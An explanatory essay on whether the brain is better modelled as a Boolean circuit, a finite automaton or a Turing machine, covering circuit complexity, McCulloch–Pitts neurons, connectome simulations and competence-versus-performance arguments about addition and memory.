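# Modelling the human brain as a Boolean circuit or as a Turing machine, and what follows for AI

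## Circuits, Turing machines and finite automata

Two of theoretical computer science's abstract models of computation come up often in discussions of the human brain. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and a Turing machine is a finite program with unlimited memory. The choice between them matters for some arguments about artificial intelligence, such as those about whether language models can reason as people do and how much computing power a machine would need to match a person.

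A brain is a mass of cells that exchange electrical pulses and chemicals. Any computational model of it keeps some features and drops others, and Boolean circuits and Turing machines both drop many. These two models work on discrete symbols, but Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". According to Philosophy of Brains' *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, he thought that brains probably operate on continuous quantities.

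How well a model of the brain works depends on its purpose. A Turing machine is useful for asking whether any machine could, in principle, reproduce what a brain does. If some mathematical function describes the brain's inputs and outputs, a Turing machine can mimic it in a very abstract sense, as *Computation and the Brain* puts it, given enough time and perhaps infinite time. This doesn't show how fast the brain works or how it is wired. Studying how many parts work at once calls for a different model. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about human societies, noting that a Turing machine performs its steps one at a time, while the gates in one layer of a circuit can all act together. A model can also combine serial and parallel processing. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose that the brain performs a slow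 series of steps, each of them massively parallel.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that takes a fixed number of input bits, n, and whose wires never form a loop. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Because there are no loops, the input bits determine the value of every gate, and these values can be worked out in order from the inputs forward. Beame (2016), in *Circuit complexity vs Turing machine complexity*, defines the size of a circuit as its number of gates and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Some textbooks also count the input nodes in the size, but the difference doesn't matter here. Depth measures time, since it is the number of steps before the answer appears if all gates whose inputs are ready switch together.

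Take a small problem, which computer scientists call PARITY: does a string of bits contain an odd number of ones?

For two bits, the answer is yes when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. Four gates are enough to compute it. An OR gate and an AND gate each receive both bits, a NOT gate flips the output of the AND gate, and a final AND gate combines the outputs of the OR and NOT gates. The longest path runs through the first AND gate, the NOT gate and the final AND gate, so the circuit has depth 3.

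The circuit for four bits has three XOR blocks. The left block receives the first two bits, the right block receives the last two, and the top block receives their outputs. The circuit has 12 gates and depth 6. On the string 1011, the left block outputs 1 and the right block outputs 0, so the top block outputs 1, which is correct because the string has three ones.

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses the same tree for strings of any length. When n is a power of two, the tree needs 4(n − 1) gates and has depth 3 log₂ n, so a string of 1,024 bits takes 4,092 gates but a depth of only 30. Each length needs its own circuit, because a circuit built for four bits has no input for a fifth. Treating PARITY as one problem for strings of all lengths therefore requires a circuit family, which is an infinite sequence of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃, … in which Cₙ handles the inputs of length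 n.

### Finite automata and Turing machines

A single finite automaton can handle inputs of any length. Wolpert (2019), in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, defines it by a finite set of states, an input alphabet, a start state, an accept state, and an update rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol. The automaton reads its input once, from left to right, and accepts it if it ends in the accept state.

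A finite automaton can compute PARITY, which tests whether a string has an odd number of 1s, using two states, EVEN and ODD. It starts in EVEN, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. On the input 1011 it moves through ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD, and it accepts because ODD is the accept state. The same two states are enough for a million bits. Wolpert concludes that no specific circuit can in general replace an automaton, because a circuit only takes inputs of a fixed length, while an automaton can take inputs of any length.

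A finite automaton is limited because its only memory is its current state. Wolpert's example is the palindrome, a string that reads the same in both directions. If an automaton has k states and there are more than k possible first halves for strings of some length, two different first halves must lead to the same state. The automaton then responds identically to whatever follows, although the right second half for one is wrong for the other. No fixed number of states is therefore enough to recognise palindromes of every length.

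A Turing machine removes this limit by adding a tape, an endless row of cells that each hold one symbol or a blank. At every step the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves its head by at most one cell, and enters its next state. It stops when it reaches a halting state, and the output is whatever is then on the tape. Here is a complete program for PARITY that erases the input as it goes and leaves one bit as the answer.

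| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Head | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 0 | blank | right | EVEN |
| EVEN | 1 | blank | right | ODD |
| ODD | 0 | blank | right | ODD |
| ODD | 1 | blank | right | EVEN |
| EVEN | blank | 0 | stays | HALT |
| ODD | blank | 1 | stays | HALT |

These six rules cover every input, and a string of n bits takes n + 1 steps. Four of the rules repeat the automaton's, since computing PARITY makes no real use of the tape. A slightly longer program uses the tape to recognize palindromes. It compares the first and last symbols, erases both, and repeats the process until it finds a mismatch or runs out of symbols. The set of rules is finite, and the machine uses the tape to store information that its states cannot hold.

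A universal Turing machine can emulate any other Turing machine, given a suitable encoding of that machine on its tape. The Church–Turing thesis, which is not a theorem, holds that a person following an algorithm, with no limit on resources, can compute exactly those functions on the natural numbers that some Turing machine can compute. The description length of an object, such as a wiring diagram, is the number of bits in its shortest specification. The equivalent quantity for strings is Kolmogorov complexity, which Wolpert defines as the length of the shortest input from which a given universal machine produces the string.

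A collection of devices is Turing-complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, the collection contains a device that computes it. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models, points out that each such device must accept inputs of unbounded length. A single circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length.

### Uniform and non-uniform computation

The Turing machine is a uniform model because one procedure handles inputs of every length. A circuit family is non-uniform, since the circuit for 4-bit inputs need not be related to the circuit for 5-bit inputs. Bun (2023), in *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes*, calls this the key conceptual difference between the two models, and in a sense the only one.

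For any fixed n, a circuit can contain a lookup table with the right answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Every yes-or-no question about bit strings therefore has a circuit family that answers it, with circuits of size around n2ⁿ. For most questions, the circuits can't be much smaller. Arora and Barak show this by counting. There are far more functions on n bits than there are small circuits, so for n of at least 100, almost every function needs a circuit of size at least 2ⁿ/(10n).

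A family of circuits, one for each input length, can compute functions that no Turing machine can, even when every circuit is tiny. In an example Beame uses, all Turing machines are numbered, and the correct output for every string of length n is 1 if the n-th machine halts when its input is n, and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can decide in general whether a machine halts. But the answer is the same for all strings of a given length, so for each n, either a circuit that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1 is correct. The definition of a circuit family doesn't require a way to determine which one. Such a family has no finite description, and for this reason *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) classes non-uniform families as physically unrealizable.

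The remedy is to require the circuit family to be uniform, meaning that a single Turing machine with limited resources can write out the description of Cₙ when given n. The PARITY family easily meets this requirement, because the machine only has to follow a short procedure that builds a binary tree of XOR blocks over n bits. The appropriate resource limit depends on the use. Arora and Barak allow the machine working memory that grows only logarithmically with n.

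The class P contains the problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᶜ steps for an input of length n and some constant c. Arora and Barak prove that a problem is in P exactly when it has a uniform circuit family of polynomial size. Any extra power that polynomial-size circuits have over polynomial-time programs therefore comes from non-uniformity.

### Advice and P/poly

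Advice gives a way to measure that extra power. It is a string that a Turing machine receives along with its input, and it may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. All 100-bit inputs therefore come with the same string, and 101-bit inputs may come with an unrelated one. PARITY needs no advice, and the halting example above needs one bit for each length.

P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuit families decide. Equivalently, it is the class of problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice.

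To get from circuits to a program with advice, we can use a description of Cₙ, listing each gate and its wires, as the advice for inputs of length n. The description has polynomial length because the circuit has polynomial size. A program can then read the list, compute the value of each gate in turn, and output the last value. The same program works for every input length because the advice contains everything specific to that length.

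Conversely, a circuit can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps on an input and its advice. Beame's construction writes the contents of the tape after each step as one row of a table, with a mark on the cell where the head stands to show the machine's state. In T steps the machine uses at most about T cells, so the table has roughly T rows and T columns. Each entry depends only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row above, and on the machine's rules, so a circuit of constant size can compute it. A copy of this small circuit at every place in the table, plus some gates that check whether the last row shows an accepting state, makes a circuit of size around T². A more careful construction, due to Pippenger and Fischer, needs only about T log T gates. The circuit has input wires for both the string and the advice, but the advice is the same for all strings of length n, so its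 wires can carry constant values. This leaves a circuit whose only input is a string of length n. If T is a polynomial, so is the circuit's size.

A polynomial-size circuit family can therefore do more than an efficient program only because of a polynomial number of extra advice bits per input length. The theorem does not specify where those bits come from. Hamilton and colleagues note that the definition assumes the best possible advice and does not count the work of finding it. That work matters for a brain, since genes and experience have to supply the wiring.

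### Threshold gates and TC0

A threshold gate models a neuron better than a two-input AND or OR gate does. It takes any number of input bits, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a set threshold. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR, and a single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT.

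Threshold gates can compute PARITY with a circuit of depth 2. For four bits, four gates each receive all the bits with weight 1 and have thresholds 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they output 1 if the string has at least one, two, three or four ones, respectively. A fifth gate adds their outputs with weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, and has threshold 1. On 1011 the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the answer is yes. For n bits, the same design takes n + 1 gates and still has depth 2.

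TC0 is the class of problems that threshold-circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size can decide. Besides PARITY, it covers sorting, multiplication and division of whole numbers. The threshold gates are needed for PARITY. In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved that circuits of only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute it in constant depth and polynomial size, even if each AND and OR gate may have any number of inputs.

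Much less is known about the limits of TC0. It lies inside NC1, the class for circuits of polynomial size whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows as log n, but nobody has proved that NC1 is any larger. This open question matters because *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) places transformers, the networks behind current language models, in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. In this strictly uniform version of TC0, a Turing machine can find the type of any gate, and whether a wire joins any two gates, in time of order log n.

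### Neurons, synapses and response times

Applying any of this to a brain requires some basic quantities, of which the number of neurons is the best measured. *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) estimates it at 86.1 billion, plus or minus 8.1 billion. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives a range of 78.8 to 95.4 billion. The older figure of 100 billion, which *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes as purported, is slightly above that range. About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up only a tenth of its mass. That leaves about 17 billion for everything else, including the whole cerebral cortex, so an argument that concerns only the cortex should use a far smaller number than 86 billion.

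Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, are harder to count. The usual working range is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or very roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Researchers extrapolate these totals from small tissue samples, and the tenfold spread carries over into any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses.

A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, and the cell often needs several more milliseconds to gather enough input to fire, so 1 to 10 milliseconds is a reasonable estimate for a single step.

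## A network of neurons as a circuit

The circuit model treats each neuron as a logic gate, since a neuron either sends a pulse or stays silent. One can then count how many gates a computation needs and how many steps it takes when the gates work in parallel.

### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

The model first appeared in McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Biophysicists were already studying neural networks mathematically. According to Piccinini (2004), the paper was new in using logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain neural mechanisms.

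McCulloch and Pitts's theory makes five assumptions. A neuron fires fully or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses receive pulses at almost the same moment, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The wiring never changes. Synapses cause the only delay that matters, so time can advance in equal steps.

*Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951) illustrates this with a neuron that has three excitatory inputs, two inhibitory inputs and a threshold of 3. It fires if all three excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and neither inhibitory input did. A threshold gate with weights of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1 and a threshold of 3 does the same thing. Inhibition in real neurons may only make firing harder instead of blocking it. McCulloch and Pitts prove that nets can do the same things with either kind of inhibition, though a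 net may need extra steps.

A net without loops is a Boolean circuit whose inputs come from the recent past. McCulloch and Pitts illustrate this with an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a brief feeling of heat, while longer contact produces only cold. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at each of the last two steps.

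Kleene generalises this to any condition on a fixed stretch of past input, provided the condition requires at least one input neuron to fire. Each acceptable pattern is detected by its own neuron, and a final neuron fires if any of these does. The answer arrives two steps after the stretch ends. This is the lookup table again, with the same weakness, since k input neurons observed for m steps can produce 2ᵏᵐ patterns.

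### Loops, memory and Kleene's theorem

A net without loops can't retain information for longer than a signal takes to travel its longest path. Kleene considered how such a net could account for an event at age 10 affecting a person's behaviour at 60. With steps of half a millisecond, the signal would have to pass through a chain of more than a trillion neurons, far more than the brain has. The net would also need extra connections for every other age at which the memory might matter. A person who lived longer than the chains could span would lose their earliest remaining day of memory with each new day.

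A single neuron can store a record that a pulse arrived if it excites itself strongly enough to keep firing indefinitely afterwards. McCulloch and Pitts also used such loops to imitate learning. Suppose a synapse starts working only after the cells on both sides of it have fired together. A net with fixed wiring can reproduce this with an extra self-exciting neuron that switches on when the two cells first fire together and lets the signal through from then on. They stressed that this is a formal equivalence and that they did not think brains learn in this way.

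Loops do not give a net unlimited memory. Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts say that a net with a tape, and the means to scan and operate it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A net with loops but no tape can compute only some of these numbers. They say both results are easy to show but give no proof.

Kleene found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops obscure and thought he had a counterexample to one of its formulas, so he developed his own. His 1951 memo led to a chapter published in 1956, whose main result is that nets of on-off neurons recognise exactly the regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata recognise. Such nets therefore cannot recognise palindromes. Kleene built the regular languages from conditions on a fixed stretch of input, using three operations: one condition or another holds, one holds immediately after another,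 or one repeats any number of times. His examples include the condition that an input neuron has fired an odd number of times, which is PARITY.

A net of N on-off neurons has 2ᴺ joint states, and its current state and input determine its next state, so it is a finite automaton. This proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, we can build a net from any automaton by giving it one neuron for each pair of a state and an input symbol, which fires when the automaton is in that state and reads that symbol. PARITY takes four such neurons, plus two for the input and a signal to mark the start. Much smaller nets are possible. Šíma (2008), in *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*, reports that about √q neurons are enough for an automaton with q states if each input bit gets four time steps.

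In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott count nerve nets among the first published versions of the finite automaton, the standard model of a machine with a fixed memory. So it began partly as a model of the brain.

### Unrolling a net into a circuit

A Boolean circuit cannot contain loops, but brains have many. Unrolling removes the loops by making a new copy of every neuron for each time step, so a net of N neurons that runs for T steps becomes a circuit with N × T neuron copies.

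1. The starting states of the N neurons become inputs to the circuit.
2. Each neuron gets a threshold gate for step 1, with that neuron's weights and threshold. Wherever neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, a wire runs from A's starting state to B's gate.
3. Each neuron gets another gate for step 2, with the same pattern of wires coming from the gates of step 1. This continues up to step T.
4. Signals from the senses enter through extra input wires at the step when they arrive.

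Every wire leads forward in time, so the circuit has no loops. It has N × T gates and depth T, a result that Šíma traces to Savage's 1972 work. Over three steps, for example, the self-exciting neuron becomes a row of three OR gates, each receiving the previous gate's output and one new input bit. The last gate outputs 1 if any of the three bits was 1. Processing a fourth bit requires a fourth gate, whereas the original neuron can process any number of bits.

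The table does the same for a whole brain, with 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10-millisecond steps. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the number of synapses, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

| Period | Steps (depth) | Threshold gates | Wires between neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 100 | 8.6 × 10¹² | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Seventy years | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

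Steps of 1 millisecond would make every number ten times larger. But the circuit's layers are all the same, so a list of the connections in one layer and the number T are enough to describe the whole circuit.

Threshold gates make the circuit look smaller than it would be with simpler gates, because one threshold gate may add up thousands of inputs. Parekh, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication*, put the largest number of inputs to a neuron at 10,000 or more in some regions of the brain. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs extra gates to do this addition. Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, show that for neural nets whose numbers have a fixed precision, the size of the Boolean version grows in proportion to the number of neurons plus the number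 of connections. Each step of the net takes time proportional to the logarithm of the largest number of connections at any neuron. For a brain, the gate count is therefore proportional to the last column of the table. The depth grows less, since log₂ 10,000 is only about 13.

Letting the synapses change has a similar effect. If each synapse has even one bit of adjustable strength, the brain's state includes far more bits for synapses than for neurons. The circuit must then contain gates that apply the learning rule to every synapse, so its size is again proportional to the last column. It needs fewer of these gates if some synapses keep their strength for many steps, because a wire can carry an unchanged value forward. With either change, the system can still be unrolled into a circuit as long as its state is finite and a fixed rule updates it.

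### Why small nets can be hard to predict

A net's behaviour can be hard to predict even if we know every connection in it. A net of 300 on-off neurons has 2³⁰⁰ joint states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and it may pass through a great many of them before repeating one.

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, study what seems to be the simplest question about such a net, which is whether a particular output neuron will ever fire if one input neuron starts active and all the other neurons start silent. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with an amount of tape polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE itself. Most computer scientists believe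 that PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

The proof builds nets that evaluate logical statements of the form "there is a value of x₃ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₁ that makes this formula true". One part of each net is a counter that steps through every combination of values. A second part checks the formula for each combination, and a third combines the results according to "there is" and "for every". The output neuron fires at some point if and only if the statement is true. Predicting whether it will ever fire is therefore at least as hard as deciding such statements, a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete.

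The neurons in the proof are very simple. Each has at most six connections, and the weights and thresholds are whole numbers between −2 and 2. The neurons all update at the same time, every signal takes exactly one step, and none misfires. Loops are essential to the proof, because the same question about a loop-free circuit can be answered in polynomial time.

The theorem also depends on there being no time limit. A 60-bit counter built as in the proof needs about 4,100 neurons and, at 10 milliseconds a step, would take around 365 million years to go through all its values. To find out whether the output neuron fires within T steps, we can unroll the net and compute its N × T gates in order, which is slow for a net the size of a brain but not exponentially slow. The theorem is also about the worst case. It shows that no method will work quickly on every net, if the usual belief about PSPACE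 is right, but real neural circuits might be much easier to analyse than the ones in the proof.

Experimenters ask which neurons a behaviour depends on, and Sharma and Srivastava extend the result to this question. In fruit flies, silencing a single pair of neurons can abolish certain feeding behaviours. Finding every neuron that is indispensable in this sense from a full description of the circuit is also PSPACE-hard.

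### Where neurons differ from gates

Kleene thought it implausible that any of the available models fitted real nerve nets exactly, and he called it unrealistic to assume that neurons make no errors. To deal with errors, he proposed running many copies of a process in parallel.

The common clock is a simplification, since neurons can fire at any moment and their signals take different times to arrive. Shorter time steps reduce the problem but require more gates, and they work only if very fine differences in timing don't matter. Šíma cites a proof by Maass that a finite network of spiking neurons can simulate any Turing machine by storing information in the exact times of its pulses. A circuit with fixed time steps would lose that information, but any noise in a real neuron's timing might also destroy it.

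Graded signals raise a similar issue. Kleene's example is breathing, which mostly depends on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood and only sometimes on conscious control. He expected that digital parts could approximate such processes, though continuous parts might remain simpler and more efficient. Later results mostly support him. Šíma reports that, for yes-or-no problems, loop-free networks of polynomial size and fixed depth compute the same functions with graded units as with on-off units, if the outputs for yes and no stay clearly apart. Still, two graded units can perform one comparison of sums that needs more and more on-off units as the input gets longer.

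The threshold neuron may be the weakest part of the model. A cortical neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, which do some processing before the signals reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tried to measure this processing in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They fed random synaptic input to a detailed biophysical simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its output pulses to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the simulation well. When NMDA receptors were removed from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

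If the result holds for real cells, a single threshold gate is not enough to model such a neuron, and the gate counts in the table are too low. It is unclear by how much, because the study fitted its network to a simulated neuron rather than to recordings from a living one, and a network found by training may be larger than the smallest circuit that would work. The circuit model can still represent such a neuron, using a small circuit instead of a single gate.

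Some chemical signals don't follow the wiring. Neurons release substances that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how other cells respond, sometimes for minutes. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in a small worm one at a time and recorded the responses of the others. The responses often differed from the predictions of a model based on the worm's anatomy, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses. A circuit can represent chemical levels as extra state, but a diagram of synapses doesn't show where to add that state.

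A brain receives a continuous stream of input, and its own actions alter what comes next. Unrolling the network into a circuit requires choosing in advance when that stream ends. At one bit per fibre every 10 milliseconds, a million sensory fibres would supply 3.6 × 10¹¹ input bits in an hour, and one more second would require a different circuit. A finite automaton suits a continuous stream better because the same automaton can process input of any length.

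### Simulations built from wiring diagrams

Since 2024, researchers have been able to test how much wiring alone explains about an entire adult brain, that of the fruit fly. Its connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this map into a simulation. The simulated neurons closely resemble threshold gates. Each one adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, but the total decays over time. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the sending neuron probably uses.

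All the simulated neurons follow the same simple rule, yet when the team activated the sugar-sensing ones, the model correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would set off the feeding movements, and experiments on living flies supported this. The simulation leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, slow chemical signals and differences in cell shape, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated. It may do best on short paths from sensation to movement, where these omissions matter least.

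Other behaviour depends on properties that the map doesn't record, such as how quickly a cell responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) fixed the connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system and set the unknown properties by training the network to detect motion in videos. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This result depended on a good guess about the circuit's function as well as on its wiring.

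Knowing a network's connections and its output is not always enough to predict its internal activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this on artificial networks, where they knew the right answer. They trained new networks with the same connections as an original network but unknown properties for the individual neurons. The new networks learned to produce the same output, but their internal activity could be quite different from the original's. Adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons removed much of this ambiguity and let the team predict the activity of the rest.

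## Why the brain's finite size does not decide the question

One argument that a brain cannot be a Turing machine is based on its finite size. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, but a brain can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. By this argument, a brain is a finite automaton or, over a fixed period, a circuit.

The first premise, that the brain has finitely many states, is hard to dispute. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), a paper about how people acquire concepts, describes the number of brain states as finite but very large. For 86 billion on-off neurons, it would be 2 to the power of 86 billion, which has about 26 billion digits. Even if graded signals allowed infinitely many states, this would make no difference to behaviour, according to an argument the philosopher Ned Block passes on in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). No physical system can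 amplify its inputs without limit, so input differences below some size never affect its outputs, and rounding the inputs finely enough would leave those outputs unchanged.

The second premise is true by definition. *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022) applies the definition strictly, so a machine with a finite tape does not count as a Turing machine and is less powerful than one. On this literal reading, the argument is valid.

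### The same argument about a laptop

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory holds about 137 billion bits, so its memory has 2 to the power of 137 billion possible states. That number is finite, so the laptop, like the brain, is a finite automaton. *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016) notes that ordinary programming languages have the full power of a Turing machine, while any actual PC is only a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is limited in proportion to the length of its input. Even this overstates the laptop's power, because its memory doesn't grow with its input. The paper adds that the difference between a Turing machine and a linear bounded automaton has almost no practical effect.

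Engineers still describe laptops with programs, partly because nobody could write out a laptop's state diagram. The diagram would also be the wrong description, because it changes with the amount of memory, while a program captures what stays the same. Doubling a laptop's memory produces a different automaton with vastly more states, but it runs the same programs. *Proof of Church's Thesis* (2012) calls everything in a Turing machine except the tape the "processor", so a machine with a finite tape and its counterpart with an infinite tape have the same processor.

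If the brain's finite size made programs the wrong way to describe it, they would also be the wrong way to describe a laptop, which is finite too. This comparison doesn't establish that programs are the right way to describe a brain, because engineers designed laptops to run programs and nobody designed the brain. The case for describing the brain with a program has to come from what people do.

### Three descriptions of addition

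Suppose a woman can add any two whole numbers of up to 20 digits. A lookup table describing this ability would list every pair of numbers with its sum. There are 10²⁰ such numbers, so the table needs 10⁴⁰ entries. Her brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, so storing one entry per synapse would take at least about 10²⁵ times as many synapses as she has.

A circuit can be much smaller. An adder for 64-bit numbers, which go up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, uses one block of gates for each column. Each block receives two bits and the carry from the column to its right. Two XOR gates compute the sum bit, while two AND gates and an OR gate compute the new carry. If XOR counts as a single gate, that makes five gates per column and 320 in all. The circuit gives the right answer for every pair of 64-bit numbers, but it has no input wires for a 65th bit.

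The rule that children learn at school is shorter still:

1. Start with the rightmost column.
2. Add the two digits and any carry, and write down the last digit of the result.
3. If the result is 10 or more, carry 1.
4. Move one column to the left and repeat until no digits or carries remain.

Together with a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, this covers numbers of every length.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque builds a thought experiment on this contrast. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty 10-digit numbers. The room contains a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty, and the entry at the end of each path is the right sum. The person can use this book to produce correct answers without adding, but it has 10²⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the universe. Storing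 only some of them doesn't help, because with 10²⁰ entries, the chance that a random list is among them is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Levesque's other book is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a 10-by-10 table of digit sums and three procedures built on it. The first adds a digit to a running total, the second repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and the third works through the columns from right to left and passes on the carry. Levesque claims that someone who memorises this book really learns to add. The third procedure stops after ten columns, but changing that limit extends it to longer numbers. Extending the giant book to numbers one digit longer would mean writing a new book 10^20 times as large.

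These descriptions differ most in what they predict for a sum the woman has never seen. Almost every 20-digit sum is new to everyone. If eight billion people each did one sum a second for a century, they would do about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ of the 10⁴⁰ pairs. A table of her past answers therefore predicts nothing about the next one. The rule predicts her answer, that she will need more time for more columns, and which mistakes she is likely to make. If she forgets the carry from the units column in 4,768 + 2,575, she will write 7,333 instead of 7,343.

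An adder with a broken carry wire would make the same mistake, so up to 64 bits the circuit predicts her answers as well as the rule does, because the circuit is the rule written out 64 times, one block per column. The circuit makes no prediction for a 65-bit sum, but the rule predicts that she will add it the same way. People who can add 19-digit numbers don't need a new lesson for 20-digit ones, so the rule is the better description on this question.

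### Competence and performance

No one can add two numbers with a trillion digits each by hand in a lifetime. A defender of the finite-size argument could say that the rule therefore describes an ability the woman doesn't have.

The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance answers the argument from the brain's finite size. Chomsky (1965) takes the subject of linguistic theory to be an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is free of memory limits, distractions and errors. Competence is this knowledge of the language, and performance is what people do with it in actual situations, which also depends on memory and attention. For example, English grammar allows "The mouse that the cat chased escaped", and also "The mouse that the cat that the dog bit chased escaped". The same rule allows further levels of nesting, but listeners soon lose track.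 A competence theory attributes this to limited memory and keeps the rule simple. Otherwise, the grammar would have to forbid the fourth or fifth level only because people fail there.

A theorist can abuse the distinction by dismissing any failed prediction as mere performance, so anyone who uses it needs evidence that the limit and the rule are separate. One test is to give people more time, or pen and paper, and see whether they get further without learning anything new about the task. If they do, the limit was not part of the rule. It also helps if the account of performance predicts where failures occur, as it does with lost carries.

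Competence doesn't have to mean the full power of a Turing machine. In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) compares human abilities, brain anatomy and formal grammars, and places human cognition at the level of nested-stack automata, well below Turing machines. A stack is a memory in which only the top item is directly available, and in a nested stack the items can themselves be stacks. *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* makes a similar conjecture. It also notes that a large enough finite automaton can simulate any fixed-size grammar of this type. But neither work describes people as finite automata. Stacks have no fixed size limit, so this account of human ability idealises memory just as Chomsky's does. The two accounts differ only on how the mind can use that memory.

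Block raises a harder problem for the idealisation. To say what someone could do with unlimited memory, we have to imagine adding memory and leaving everything else unchanged. This makes sense for a laptop, where memory is a separate part. In a brain, memory might be so closely tied to language processing that adding more makes no sense.

### Does the brain have a read-write memory?

Charles Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that brains must have a memory like a computer's, which can store a value and supply it to later computations. One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs nearly straight back to its nest. To do this, it has to keep a running total of how far it has moved in each direction. Another is the scrub jay, a bird that hides food in many places and later acts as if it remembers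 what it hid, where, and how long ago.

Their argument against machines without such a store resembles the argument against the addition table. Suppose an animal has to remember 30 quantities, each with 100 possible values. There are 10⁶⁰ combinations, so no machine could have separate hardware for each one. Thirty slots of seven bits each, 210 bits in total, can hold any combination, and one procedure can read any slot. The 210 bits still have more than 10⁶⁰ joint states, so formally both machines are finite automata of about the same size. They differ in how they are organised, which the finite-size argument leaves out.

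Gallistel and King doubt that changes in synapses could provide this memory. Many different histories can leave a synapse with the same strength, so it is unclear how the brain could recover a particular number from that strength. They suspect that molecules inside the neuron may hold the memory.

Connectionists, who explain cognition by networks of simple units with adjustable connections, can reply that a group of neurons that excite one another can hold a quantity as its level of activity, which new inputs can raise or lower. This would be enough for the ant's running total, and it is a graded version of the self-exciting neuron that McCulloch and Pitts used. Many synapses together can also store a pattern that a network recalls when it receives part of it, even if no single synapse records anything readable. Granger defines reading and writing broadly enough to include both changes in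 synapses and activity that circulates in loops.

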